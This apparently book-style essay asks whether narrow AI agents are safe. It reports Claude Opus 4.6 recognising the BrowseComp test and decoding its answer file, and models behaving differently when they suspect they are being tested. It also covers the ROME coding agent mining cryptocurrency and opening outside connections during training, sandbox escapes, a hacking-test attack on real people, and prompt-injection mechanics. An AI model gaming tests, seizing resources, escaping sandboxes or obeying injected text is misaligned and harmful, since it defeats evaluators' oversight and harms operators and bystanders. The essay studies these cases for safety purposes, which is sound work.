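Code can't enforce every rule. The remaining rules covered things like tone, invented information and the order in which to ask questions, so an assistant could still mislead a customer about refunds with every check in place. Some rules also depend on interpretation. For example, the airline assistant must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation", but the tool would then stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money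 back".

People also have to come up with the rules for an airline or a hospital, whereas chess comes with a complete set. Hong and colleagues left out ten enforceable medical rules because they lacked the expertise to fill in details such as the right dosage units for each drug. A language model had written the medical rules, and language models played the users in all three tests.

Stein's data partly support both sides. Narrow tools still make up most of what developers publish, and Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened. But general tools are gaining in downloads, and they are harder to control. A company can block a tool that transfers cryptocurrency if it doesn't need one. A browser can download a necessary file or malware, so blocking it would also stop useful work. Browsers also expose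 the agent to text written by strangers.

### How long a task agents can complete

Ten steps is a tight limit for current agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it predicts the agent will complete half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how far ahead the agent plans or how long it can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

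METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has each agent attempt every task six times. It then fits a curve to the results. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length *t* at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* were 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

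METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Earlier in the year, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the task length at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

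The trend is more certain than the individual figures. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but the human completion times for most of them are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours.

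A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's original tasks were self-contained and had answers that a computer could check, and agents do worse on other kinds of work. In the November update, models were asked to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

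Longer tasks involve more tool calls, and each call is another chance to do damage. If one call in a thousand is harmful and the errors are independent, a task with 10 calls has about a 1% chance of including a harmful one, and a task with 1,000 calls has about a 63% chance. A check in code applies to every call in the same way, but a person who has to approve a thousand calls will probably stop reading them.

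## A web-searching agent that recognised its test

An agent that searches the web has a narrower job than a shop's assistant that issues refunds and runs programs. It reads pages until it can answer, then stops. In early 2026 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,266 research questions. On two of them, the model worked out that it was taking a test, found the published answers and used them.

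The questions came from BrowseComp, an OpenAI test. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), they cover topics from entertainment to geography, and people wrote them to be hard to answer but easy to mark. A question might list obscure details about a short-lived television series and ask for its name. The question writers also confirmed that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could solve them.

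Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes two set-ups for testing the model. In the first, a single agent could search the web, open pages, and write and run programs. It could use up to 10 million tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) before it had to answer. In the second, a coordinating agent could only start other agents, which did the research with the first agent's tools. Most questions needed far less than the limit, but on very hard ones the single agent did noticeably better with 10 million tokens than with one million.

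### From a failed search to the answer file

Anthropic described what happened in March 2026, and The Decoder retells it in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. The model began with ordinary research. In one case it processed about 30 million tokens, three times the single agent's limit. It ran hundreds of searches across dozens of sites in twelve languages without finding the answer.

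The model then began to examine the question itself, which was so specific that the model suspected someone had made it up, perhaps for an exam or a test of language models. It wrote that the question might come from GAIA, another test for AI agents. It also considered that the question might have no answer and be meant to test whether an AI would admit that it couldn't find one. It checked 122 GAIA questions, ruled that test out and worked through others it knew of. Eventually it sent out more agents to run searches aimed at BrowseComp.

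The test's questions and answers were online in scrambled form. The model found the file, looked for another copy when its tools couldn't read the first, and recovered the answers to all 1,266 questions. In one of the two cases it confirmed the answer with an ordinary search before submitting it, and in the other it submitted the answer straight away.

The model tried the same approach on 16 more questions and failed, for example because a site required a login. On four questions, it stopped looking for the answer and searched only for the test, and never gave a usable reply.

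It was reasonable for the agent to suspect a test after so many failures. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 questions an agent receives come from tests. Suppose also that 80% of test questions are still unanswered after 300 searches, because people wrote them to defeat AI systems, compared with only 5% of ordinary questions. That leaves 80 unanswered test questions and 45 unanswered ordinary ones, so an unanswered question has a 64% chance of coming from a test, up from 10% before any searching. But an agent can draw this conclusion only if it has some idea of what a test is.

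### How often it happened

The model recognised the test and used its answers on 0.16% of the questions, and tried to do so on 1.4%. Anthropic corrected the model's scores for a wider category, which it calls "unintended solutions". In the multi-agent set-up, an improved check found 11 answers that Opus 4.6 had taken from test materials. In two cases, the agents had first recognised the test. The other nine were ordinary leaks, in which the agents came across the material without first working out that they were in a test.

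Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and ran those 11 questions again. The agents still got eight right, so the model could answer most of them without the leaks. For the single agent, Anthropic simply marked the flagged answers wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, contains similar corrections.

| Model and set-up | Flagged answers | Original score | Corrected score |
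|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

Opus 4.6 had 0.24% of its answers flagged with one agent and 0.87% with several. These rates combine leaks with recognition of the test, so we can't use them to work out how much more often a group of agents recognises a test than a single agent does. A group also searches more, which gives it more chances to find a leak. If one search has a 0.24% chance of ending in a leaked answer, four independent searches have a chance of about 0.95%, which is close to the observed 0.87%.

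The two rates were much closer for Sonnet 4.6, at 0.71% and 0.87%. The larger gap for Opus 4.6 rests on only 14 answers, so it could be partly chance. The single-agent counts also include only answers that an earlier check had missed.

None of the corrections changed a score by as much as one percentage point. Anthropic had a similar problem with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions. It blocked a list of web pages, had another model look for leaked answers in every transcript, and had people review the flagged transcripts. The improved check found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The leaks hardly matter to anyone who only wants to know how good these models are at research.

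The two recognitions matter instead because they show an agent using knowledge about its own situation. Anthropic treats the 18 runs that independently arrived at the same strategy as evidence of a reproducible pattern. But all 18 were runs of one model on one set of questions, so they are weaker evidence about other agents.

### What the model knew about its own situation

BrowseComp is a bounded task. Each question has one short answer, and the run ends when the agent submits an answer. Nobody asked the agent to consider who wrote the question or why, but it did so because knowing this was useful.

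The second reason for thinking narrow systems harmless, that they have no model of the world outside their task, is the one that failed in the BrowseComp runs. Any language model knows about things outside its task, but in these runs that knowledge changed what the agent did.

Some of the knowledge came from training. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on public web text up to May 2025, and by then people had written a great deal about AI tests. The model suggested GAIA by name and mentioned questions that test whether an AI will admit it can't find an answer. OpenAI had published BrowseComp in April 2025, so the training text may have included a description of it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says this is the first documented case of a model identifying and solving a test in this way without knowing beforehand which test it was.

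The rest came from the web, which contained a description of the test the model was taking, along with the answers. People keep publishing more about the test after a model's training ends, and a searching agent can find it. For example, *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* explains how people wrote the BrowseComp questions and uses 120 of them to make a test small enough for academic laboratories to run.

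A chess engine has neither source of knowledge. It learns from chess positions, and its moves can't retrieve information about the tournament it is playing in. An engine such as Stockfish therefore doesn't represent the possibility that someone chose its opponent to test it.

The closest comparison is the imaginary chess engine that included an operator in its model and chose its moves partly for their effect on that person. Opus 4.6 similarly took account of the people who had set its question. But it used this knowledge to find the answer, and it did not try to stop anyone from ending the test in any of the reported runs.

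The other two grounds concern the action space and instrumental reach. The action space was open before the first search, because the agents could run programs and request pages from sites that anyone might control. The runs are not evidence that the agents had instrumental reach. An answer file for BrowseComp has very little use outside BrowseComp. The agents gained no money or accounts from it, and although the long searches used a lot of computing power, Anthropic had provided that power for the purpose.

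The strategy required a combination of knowledge, tools and planning. Without knowledge of AI tests, the model would have had no reason to look for one. Without web access, it could have suspected a test but not acted on the suspicion, and without the ability to run programs, it couldn't have read the file it found. It also needed to plan, because identifying the test didn't help it reach the answer until several steps later.

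The plan was worthwhile because a correct answer scored the same whether it came from research or from the answer file. The objective was therefore incomplete in Russell's sense. The strategy worked in only 2 of 18 attempts (11%), but that may still have been better than continuing to search. If another hundred ordinary searches had a 5% chance of success, an agent optimising only for its score would do better to look for the file.

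### The objection that the key was public

*Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, disputes headlines that made the case sound like a break-in, calling that account disinformation. OpenAI had put the key in the same public file as the scrambled answers, and the code for reading the file was also public. The post argues that the scrambling was only there to keep plain answers out of search engines, and that a model following published instructions hasn't broken any security. It adds that real access controls worked, with login requirements blocking six of the model's attempts and limits on file types stopping three more.

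The agent's instructions also support the critics. Its job was to find answers on the web, and nobody had told it that some pages were off limits. Anthropic accepts this, which is why it doesn't classify the behaviour as an alignment failure, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't want. A person told to find an answer by any available means might also use an answer key they found online.

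These points refute the claim that Opus 4.6 defeated a security system or disobeyed anyone. We can't tell from the runs whether it would have left the answer file alone if Anthropic had told it to. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, capable models often broke rules in their written instructions, but those were different models doing different jobs.

The objection doesn't affect what happened earlier, because the model had worked out that it was in a test, and which one, before it unscrambled anything. That inference would have been just as sound if OpenAI had published the answers in plain text, and the remaining steps would have been easier. flyingpenguin also concedes that the way the model got round obstacles is "the genuinely interesting finding". When one copy of the file was unusable, the model looked for another, as an airline's assistant might try a different flight when the first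 is full.

The case is less alarming in one respect, because the answers were poorly protected and an ordinary measure such as a login would probably have prevented both successes. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic responded by blocking search results that contained any variation of the name "BrowseComp". Like the cap on a shop assistant's refunds, this check is ordinary code and applies regardless of what the model has inferred.

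But a filter on names blocks only pages containing the names people thought to list. A page that reprints a question without naming the test would get past it. The filter also doesn't change the model's training, so the model could still suspect it is being tested and answer differently. Anthropic recommends treating the integrity of tests as a continuing contest rather than a problem designers can solve once. It also says the case raises concerns about how far a model might go to complete a task, especially in long and expensive runs.

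### Recognition of tests since then

Recognising the test could only raise a score on BrowseComp, but in a safety test it could hide a problem, because developers use safety tests to predict how a model will behave when people rely on it. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes two properties. *Evaluation awareness* is a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it writes this down. *Evaluation invariance* is the extent to which the system behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested.

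Test awareness is now common among AI models. The Decoder cites research by the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme and Apollo Research in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as an agent, scored 0.95 at telling tests from real work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

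A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without concluding that it is, and the thought may not affect its behaviour. The figure also comes only from tests. If the model wondered about this just as often during real work, the thought would give almost no evidence of which situation it was in.

Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which cheema describes. An investigator examines the model's internal activity during simulated conversations and tasks, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the model treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the investigator could connect this treatment of the situation as a test to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's choices changed, or whether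 they became better or worse.

The more a model's behaviour changes when it believes it is being tested, the more tests can understate how often it misbehaves in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks that it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it believes it is in a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 1%, or about 0.14% of runs. If it believes it is in a test in only 20% of real tasks, the rate in use will be 0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 1%, or 0.82%, which is six times as high. If the model behaves the same way whatever it believes, the two rates will be equal. Anthropic encourages this consistency in the document that sets out how Claude should act. Claude may point out that it might be in a test, but Anthropic asks it to behave as if the consequences could be real.

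A model can also be wrong about its situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident at AISI in July 2026. During a test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test.

When the researchers recreated the situation in simulation, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were part of the test. Opus 4.6 correctly guessed that its question came from a test. Mythos 5 was also in a test, but it wrongly concluded that everyone it could reach was part of the test too. Knowing about AI tests can therefore make an agent more dangerous if it leads the agent to treat real people as simulated.

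But mistaken beliefs don't explain everything the model did. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation.

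### Instructions hidden in web pages

Web access also lets strangers write part of an agent's input. A chess engine's opponent can influence it only by making legal moves, but a web page can contain any text, including text addressed to the agents that read it.

In a *prompt injection*, someone places instructions in material that an agent is likely to read, hoping that the agent will follow them. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotel prices, and one hotel's page contains an instruction, hidden from human visitors, for AI agents to recommend that hotel whatever it costs. The agent's software adds the page to the text that contains the user's request, and the model chooses its next step based on that text. Nothing in the format forces the model to treat the request as a command and the page as information, so it has to learn the difference in training.

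The attack can work even if the agent has no unwanted aims of its own, because an agent that is trying to help the user can mistake a stranger's instruction for part of the job. The user doesn't have to do anything unwise beyond sending the agent to a page that somebody else controls.

Developers have made considerable progress against such attacks. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection was among its largest improvements over the previous model. The attacks failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every test of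 this kind.

Attacks may still sometimes succeed, even though none did in the 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Real attackers can also study a model after its release and keep trying until something works. OpenAI said in December 2025 that developers might never solve prompt injection completely.

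The damage from a successful attack depends on the agent's tools. A stranger who takes control of a shop's assistant can't make it refund more than $5,000 a day if ordinary code enforces that limit. But a stranger could misuse even an agent that only reads web pages, because reading a page means sending a request to whoever runs the site. If the agent has also read the user's private e-mail, a page could contain a hidden instruction to include some of that e-mail in the next request. Limiting an agent to tools that only read data therefore doesn't close its action space.

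## A coding agent that mined cryptocurrency during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes how the team built a coding agent called ROME. It reports that during training on Alibaba's cloud servers, the agent used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to a computer outside the network, though none of its tasks called for either. Unlike the agents that found the BrowseComp answers, ROME gained something it could use for other purposes.

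Mining means running calculations for a digital currency's network in exchange for new coins. It turns computing power into money without an employer or a bank. Axios' March 2026 news report *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* notes that digital money gives AI agents a way into the economy.

### Programming tasks in a sandbox

ROME is a language model that does programming tasks, such as fixing bugs, by typing commands into a computer. Each training task came with a description, the files to work on, instructions for setting up the computer, and tests that the finished program had to pass. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted a task in a sandbox through the usual loop of tool calls, and a scoring program gave the whole attempt a single score. Training then made the model more likely to repeat its choices from high-scoring attempts, and the updated model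 made the next batch of attempts.

The team's software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, each with its own task, so an agent that crashes or damages its files can't disturb the others. It also limits which outside computers each sandbox can contact. The sandbox was supposed to contain the effects of an agent that can type any command, much as the rules of chess keep every effect of a move on the board.

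A model like this has already learned a great deal from people and other models before reinforcement learning begins. The team collected code from about a million GitHub projects and examples of command-line work, including server administration, from developers' forums. One stage of training used about 300 billion tokens of recorded behaviour from stronger models, including Claude, working in simulated environments.

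The finished ROME was good for its size but not exceptional. It solved 57.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and 24.7% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder test of command-line work.

### What the firewall detected

The first sign of trouble came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a mistake in the network settings or an intruder.

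But the violations kept coming back, at irregular times and in several training runs. The team matched the alert times to its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was running code. The logs of those attempts showed that the agent had made the tool calls that led to the traffic.

The team considered the outside connection the most striking case. A connection started from the inside can get past defences meant to keep outsiders out, and it weakens the operators' control over the machine. The mining diverted computing power from training, raised costs and exposed the company to legal trouble.

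The agent obtained computing power for a purpose that was of no use to its trainers, and it also gained access to an outside machine. Both resources are useful for almost any goal. The agent is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a system built for one kind of work won't acquire such resources, even if it had no goal beyond its tasks.

### How much the logs establish

When many attempts run at once, the timing of an alert isn't enough to show which attempt caused it. Suppose the servers handle 10,000 attempts a day and each lasts five minutes. About 35 are then running at any moment, so every alert coincides with some attempt, whatever caused it. The timing is informative only if the alerts point to particular machines or the same kind of attempt recurs. The team reports that the alerts consistently matched specific attempts, and that it then found the relevant tool calls in the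 logs, which are much stronger evidence than the timing.

Even a tool call doesn't prove what the agent was trying to do, because a command can run a file the agent never examined. If an agent installed a software package in which a criminal had hidden a mining program, the firewall would detect mining traffic and the log would show that the agent had started it. The team reports that the agent itself set up and used the outside connection, which makes this explanation less likely. But the report doesn't include the full logs, so nobody outside the team can check.

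The team also judged that the tasks neither requested these acts nor needed them. It is easy to tell what a task requested by reading its instructions, but harder to tell what it needed, because an agent that is stuck may try things that look pointless to a person, such as searching the internal network for a missing file. Still, it is hard to see how mining could help a program pass its tests.

The account also gives no rates, so the agent might have done this in one attempt in a hundred or one in a million. It refers only to "the agent", so it is unclear which version of the model was responsible and how much reinforcement learning that version had been through.

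Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much an incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents, or one in 120 million. An earlier search covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have had internet access during such a test, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. The second rate is a better guide to what happens when a model can reach the internet.

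There is no count of incidents or attempts for ROME. There is good evidence that a coding agent did these things more than once during training, but very little evidence about how often.

### Three explanations

The team calls the acts "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The two terms don't fit together well, because an instrumental act is a means to a goal, while a side effect serves no goal. At least three processes could have produced the same alerts.

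The agent may have pursued resources as a means to something else, as Omohundro predicted for his chess robot. It may have imitated its training data, since people write a lot about mining and remote connections. Or it may have tried many things during training and kept trying these two because they didn't lower its score.

| Explanation | When the acts occur | What the agent does with its gains | Change during training |
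|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of resources | When money, computing power or access would help | Keeps them or uses them | More frequent if they raise the score |
| Imitation | When a task resembles situations in which people do these things | Nothing in particular | Already present before reinforcement learning |
| Exploration without a penalty | Scattered across tasks | Nothing in particular | Roughly steady until something penalises them |

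Exploration can't fully explain the behaviour, because an agent that typed characters at random would almost never produce a working command. A model explores by varying what it has already learned to write, so something in its earlier training must have made these commands likely enough to try. Imitation therefore explains where the behaviour came from, and exploration explains why it lasted.

Mining can easily persist when training scores only the whole attempt. Suppose training encourages everything the agent did in a successful attempt and discourages everything it did in a failed one. If half of all attempts pass their tests, whether or not the agent mines, then mining is encouraged as much as it is discouraged, and on average stays equally common. If mining slows the computer so much that only 45% of attempts with mining pass, training gradually makes it rarer. The evolved tic-tac-toe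 player was different because crashing an opponent's program won it the match.

The few available details support different explanations. The violations recurred irregularly over several runs, which fits exploration and counts slightly against a habit that grew because it was rewarded. But the agent also used the outside connection it opened, which looks a little more like pursuit of something. It would help to know whether the agent tried to keep any coins, whether violations were more common on tasks where extra computing power was useful, and whether the model already committed them before reinforcement learning.

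### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Judging whether the pursuit of resources is a likely explanation for the mining depends partly on theory. The off-switch example with a chess engine compared a few options under one objective. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues studied what happens across objectives in general.

The analysis uses a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the world is in one of several states, each action leads to a new state with known probabilities, and each state gives a reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an *optimal* policy gets the highest total reward, where the designer can choose to discount later rewards. The power of a state is roughly how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible objectives.

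In a small example, an agent can be running on computer X, running on computer Y, or off. While it is on, it can stay where it is, move to the other computer or switch itself off. Once off, it stays off. The three states give rewards of 3, 2 and 1 per step, in one of six possible orders. The agent starts on X and the process lasts many steps, so the best policy is to go to the state with a reward of 3 and stay there.

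| Reward on X | Reward on Y | Reward when off | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Stay on X |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Stay on X |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Move to Y |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Move to Y |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Switch off |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Switch off |

The agent avoids switching off in four cases out of six. Any three different rewards would give the same count. If there were nine computers, being off would be best in only one case in ten. Staying on is best more often because it leads to more places, so the best place is more likely to be among them, even though nothing in the example rewards survival itself.

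The theorem generalises this. Suppose one action leaves open a copy of every future that a second action leaves open, and possibly others too. If we shuffle any objective's rewards among the states in every possible way, then under certain conditions on which states the agent can reach, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as favour the second. "Tend to" in the paper's title refers to this count, not to the probability that a real system will behave in a certain way.

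The proof assumes a finite number of states and an agent that always acts optimally, which no trained model does. It also assigns rewards to states and gives equal weight to every objective produced by shuffling those rewards among the states.

A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption of optimality. It requires only that the decision-maker be *retargetable*, meaning that a change in its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose the agent in the example makes mistakes, ending up in the state with the highest reward 60% of the time, the second-highest 30% and the lowest 10%. It is still more likely to be on than off in four of the six cases. For instance, when the reward for being off is 2, the agent stays on 70% of the time.

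An agent that ignored its rewards and picked one of the three states at random would also stay on two-thirds of the time, because two of the three states leave it on. So someone reading the ROME logs can't tell whether an agent has a reason to stay on just from seeing that it usually does.

### Gallow's and Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine the same question and reaches a more modest conclusion. A rational agent whose desires are drawn at random is biased toward options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. But these biases can conflict, and Gallow admits to having no idea which will prevail in a particular decision.

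The three-state example shows how they conflict. Suppose the agent can still choose between on and off, but if it stays on, a coin toss decides whether it spends the rest of its time on X or Y. Staying on is now worth the average of those two rewards. If the reward for being off is 1, staying on is better, at 2.5. If it is 3, staying on is worse, at 1.5. If it is 2, the options tie. Staying on is no longer better in most cases, although just as many states are reachable, because extra possibilities help the agent only if it can choose among them.

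Seizing computing power gives an agent more to work with, but it also risks discovery, which would leave the outcome to other people. If we assume only that the agent's desires are random, we can't tell which effect matters more.

One reply is that Gallow's simpler models leave out the kind of action under dispute. Acquiring money or computing power puts an agent in a better position to act later, whatever it then decides to do. A model with a single choice includes no later actions, so it isn't evidence for or against this idea. The bias Gallow finds towards options that leave more choices later is close to what Turner and colleagues proved.

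Gallow answers that the theory of rationality involved is entirely standard, and that the assumption most open to challenge is the one about how to spread probability over possible desires. Anyone who rejects a random draw should propose something better. I think the dispute depends mainly on that assumption, because nobody trains an agent by drawing its objective at random.

Training could make power-seeking more likely than you would expect from the count, if developers reward agents for running businesses or completing month-long projects. It could also make power-seeking much less likely. If nine out of ten training processes produced an agent that got the most reward from finishing the job and switching off, nine out of ten agents would switch off, even though staying on is better under four of the six orders in the table.

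In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad disputes a different step. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2012 that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad argues that this doesn't follow, because something can be useful to an agent that never pursues it. Stockfish, for example, would play better with more processor threads but never tries to get them.

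Stockfish has no move that adds threads. An optimal agent that could add them would do so whenever the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends this prediction to trained agents, but only insofar as they optimise the reward used to train them. The theorems don't establish how far they do so, which has to be tested by experiment.

*Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about superintelligence, defends Bostrom's inference by comparing it to driving. Almost all drivers need to stop for fuel, wherever they are going, which is a good reason to expect fuel stops on long journeys. Although fuel is useful in general, a driver with a full tank and a mile to go has no reason to stop.

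### What the theory implies for ROME

During ROME's training, a program scored each attempt at a task when it ended, and the next attempt began in a fresh sandbox. Mining used up computing power and the coins couldn't make a program pass its tests, so an optimal agent for that score would not have mined. The outside connection and the searches of the internal network are easier to explain as means to an end, because a blocked agent might use them to find a missing file or piece of software.

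Mining would be useful as a means only if the agent had acquired an objective that extended beyond the current attempt. This is possible, because training can produce objectives that differ from the score, but the published evidence doesn't require this extra assumption. Imitation followed by exploration without a penalty requires only what the training is known to have included, which is a vast amount of human computer use and a score for each attempt. It is the better explanation of the mining for now, though full logs could show that it is wrong.

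This verdict is less reassuring than it may seem, because the computing power costs the same whether the agent wanted money or was copying a forum post. The motive matters more once people intervene. A copied habit should fade when training penalises it, but an agent that valued resources would have a reason to look for another way to get them.

### Closing the way out and changing the behaviour

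The team responded mainly with new training data. It placed hazards in ordinary tasks, such as a temptation to change protected system files as a shortcut, and produced example attempts that completed the work safely. It used these examples in later training. Axios reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the agent. The account of the incident has no before-and-after figures, so it doesn't show how well any of this worked.

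Network limits work regardless of the agent's reasons, provided the limits hold. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

OpenAI has since ended all live internet access during frontier training, as described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the decision to a series of incidents. Models in training now use a stored copy of the web, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). An agent can still learn to search and read pages this way, but its requests don't reach the real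 sites.

OpenAI also has safeguards in case the barrier fails. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a separate mechanism can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. By comparison, Knight Capital's router ran for 45 minutes while its staff looked for the fault. But the 35 seconds start only when someone or something gives the order, and ROME's trainers at first mistook the alerts for an ordinary security problem.

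Cutting off the internet during training does not restrict deployed agents, many of which need live access to be useful. For those agents, it matters whether developers can change how often a model goes beyond its limits when it has the chance. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded whether models used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%.

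That is a drop of more than 90% between two models in the same series, even though the later one is better at finding security flaws. Greater ability evidently doesn't have to bring more of this behaviour. But 3.1% is still a high rate for an agent that works all day. If each task carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one breach would reach 50% after 22 tasks. Ordinary tasks should be much less risky, since Anthropic built these scenarios to leave a way out.

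The comparison has a serious weakness, because some of the improvement could come from Mythos 5.2 behaving better when it suspects it is being tested. It voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

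## Proposals to keep powerful AI narrow

OpenAI cut off live internet access during training only after a series of incidents. Other researchers want to design powerful AI that has, from the start, at least one of the properties that let people trust a chess engine: a closed action space, no model of the world outside the task, or no instrumental reach. Few of them rely on the AI having no model of the outside world, because an AI that knows nothing beyond its task is of little use for most work.

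### Tools that only advise

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, for overlooking "tool AI". Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern quotes Karnofsky's argument at length and then disputes it. Karnofsky divides an AI program's work into two steps. The program first uses its data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then summarises the result for a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these steps in nearly all software, and so could choose to build a tool.

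The proposal relies on the AI lacking the means to pursue goals in the world. The AI can still influence what happens through its advice, though, because people act on it. Gwern makes this point about Google Maps itself, which can worsen traffic by giving each driver the best route.

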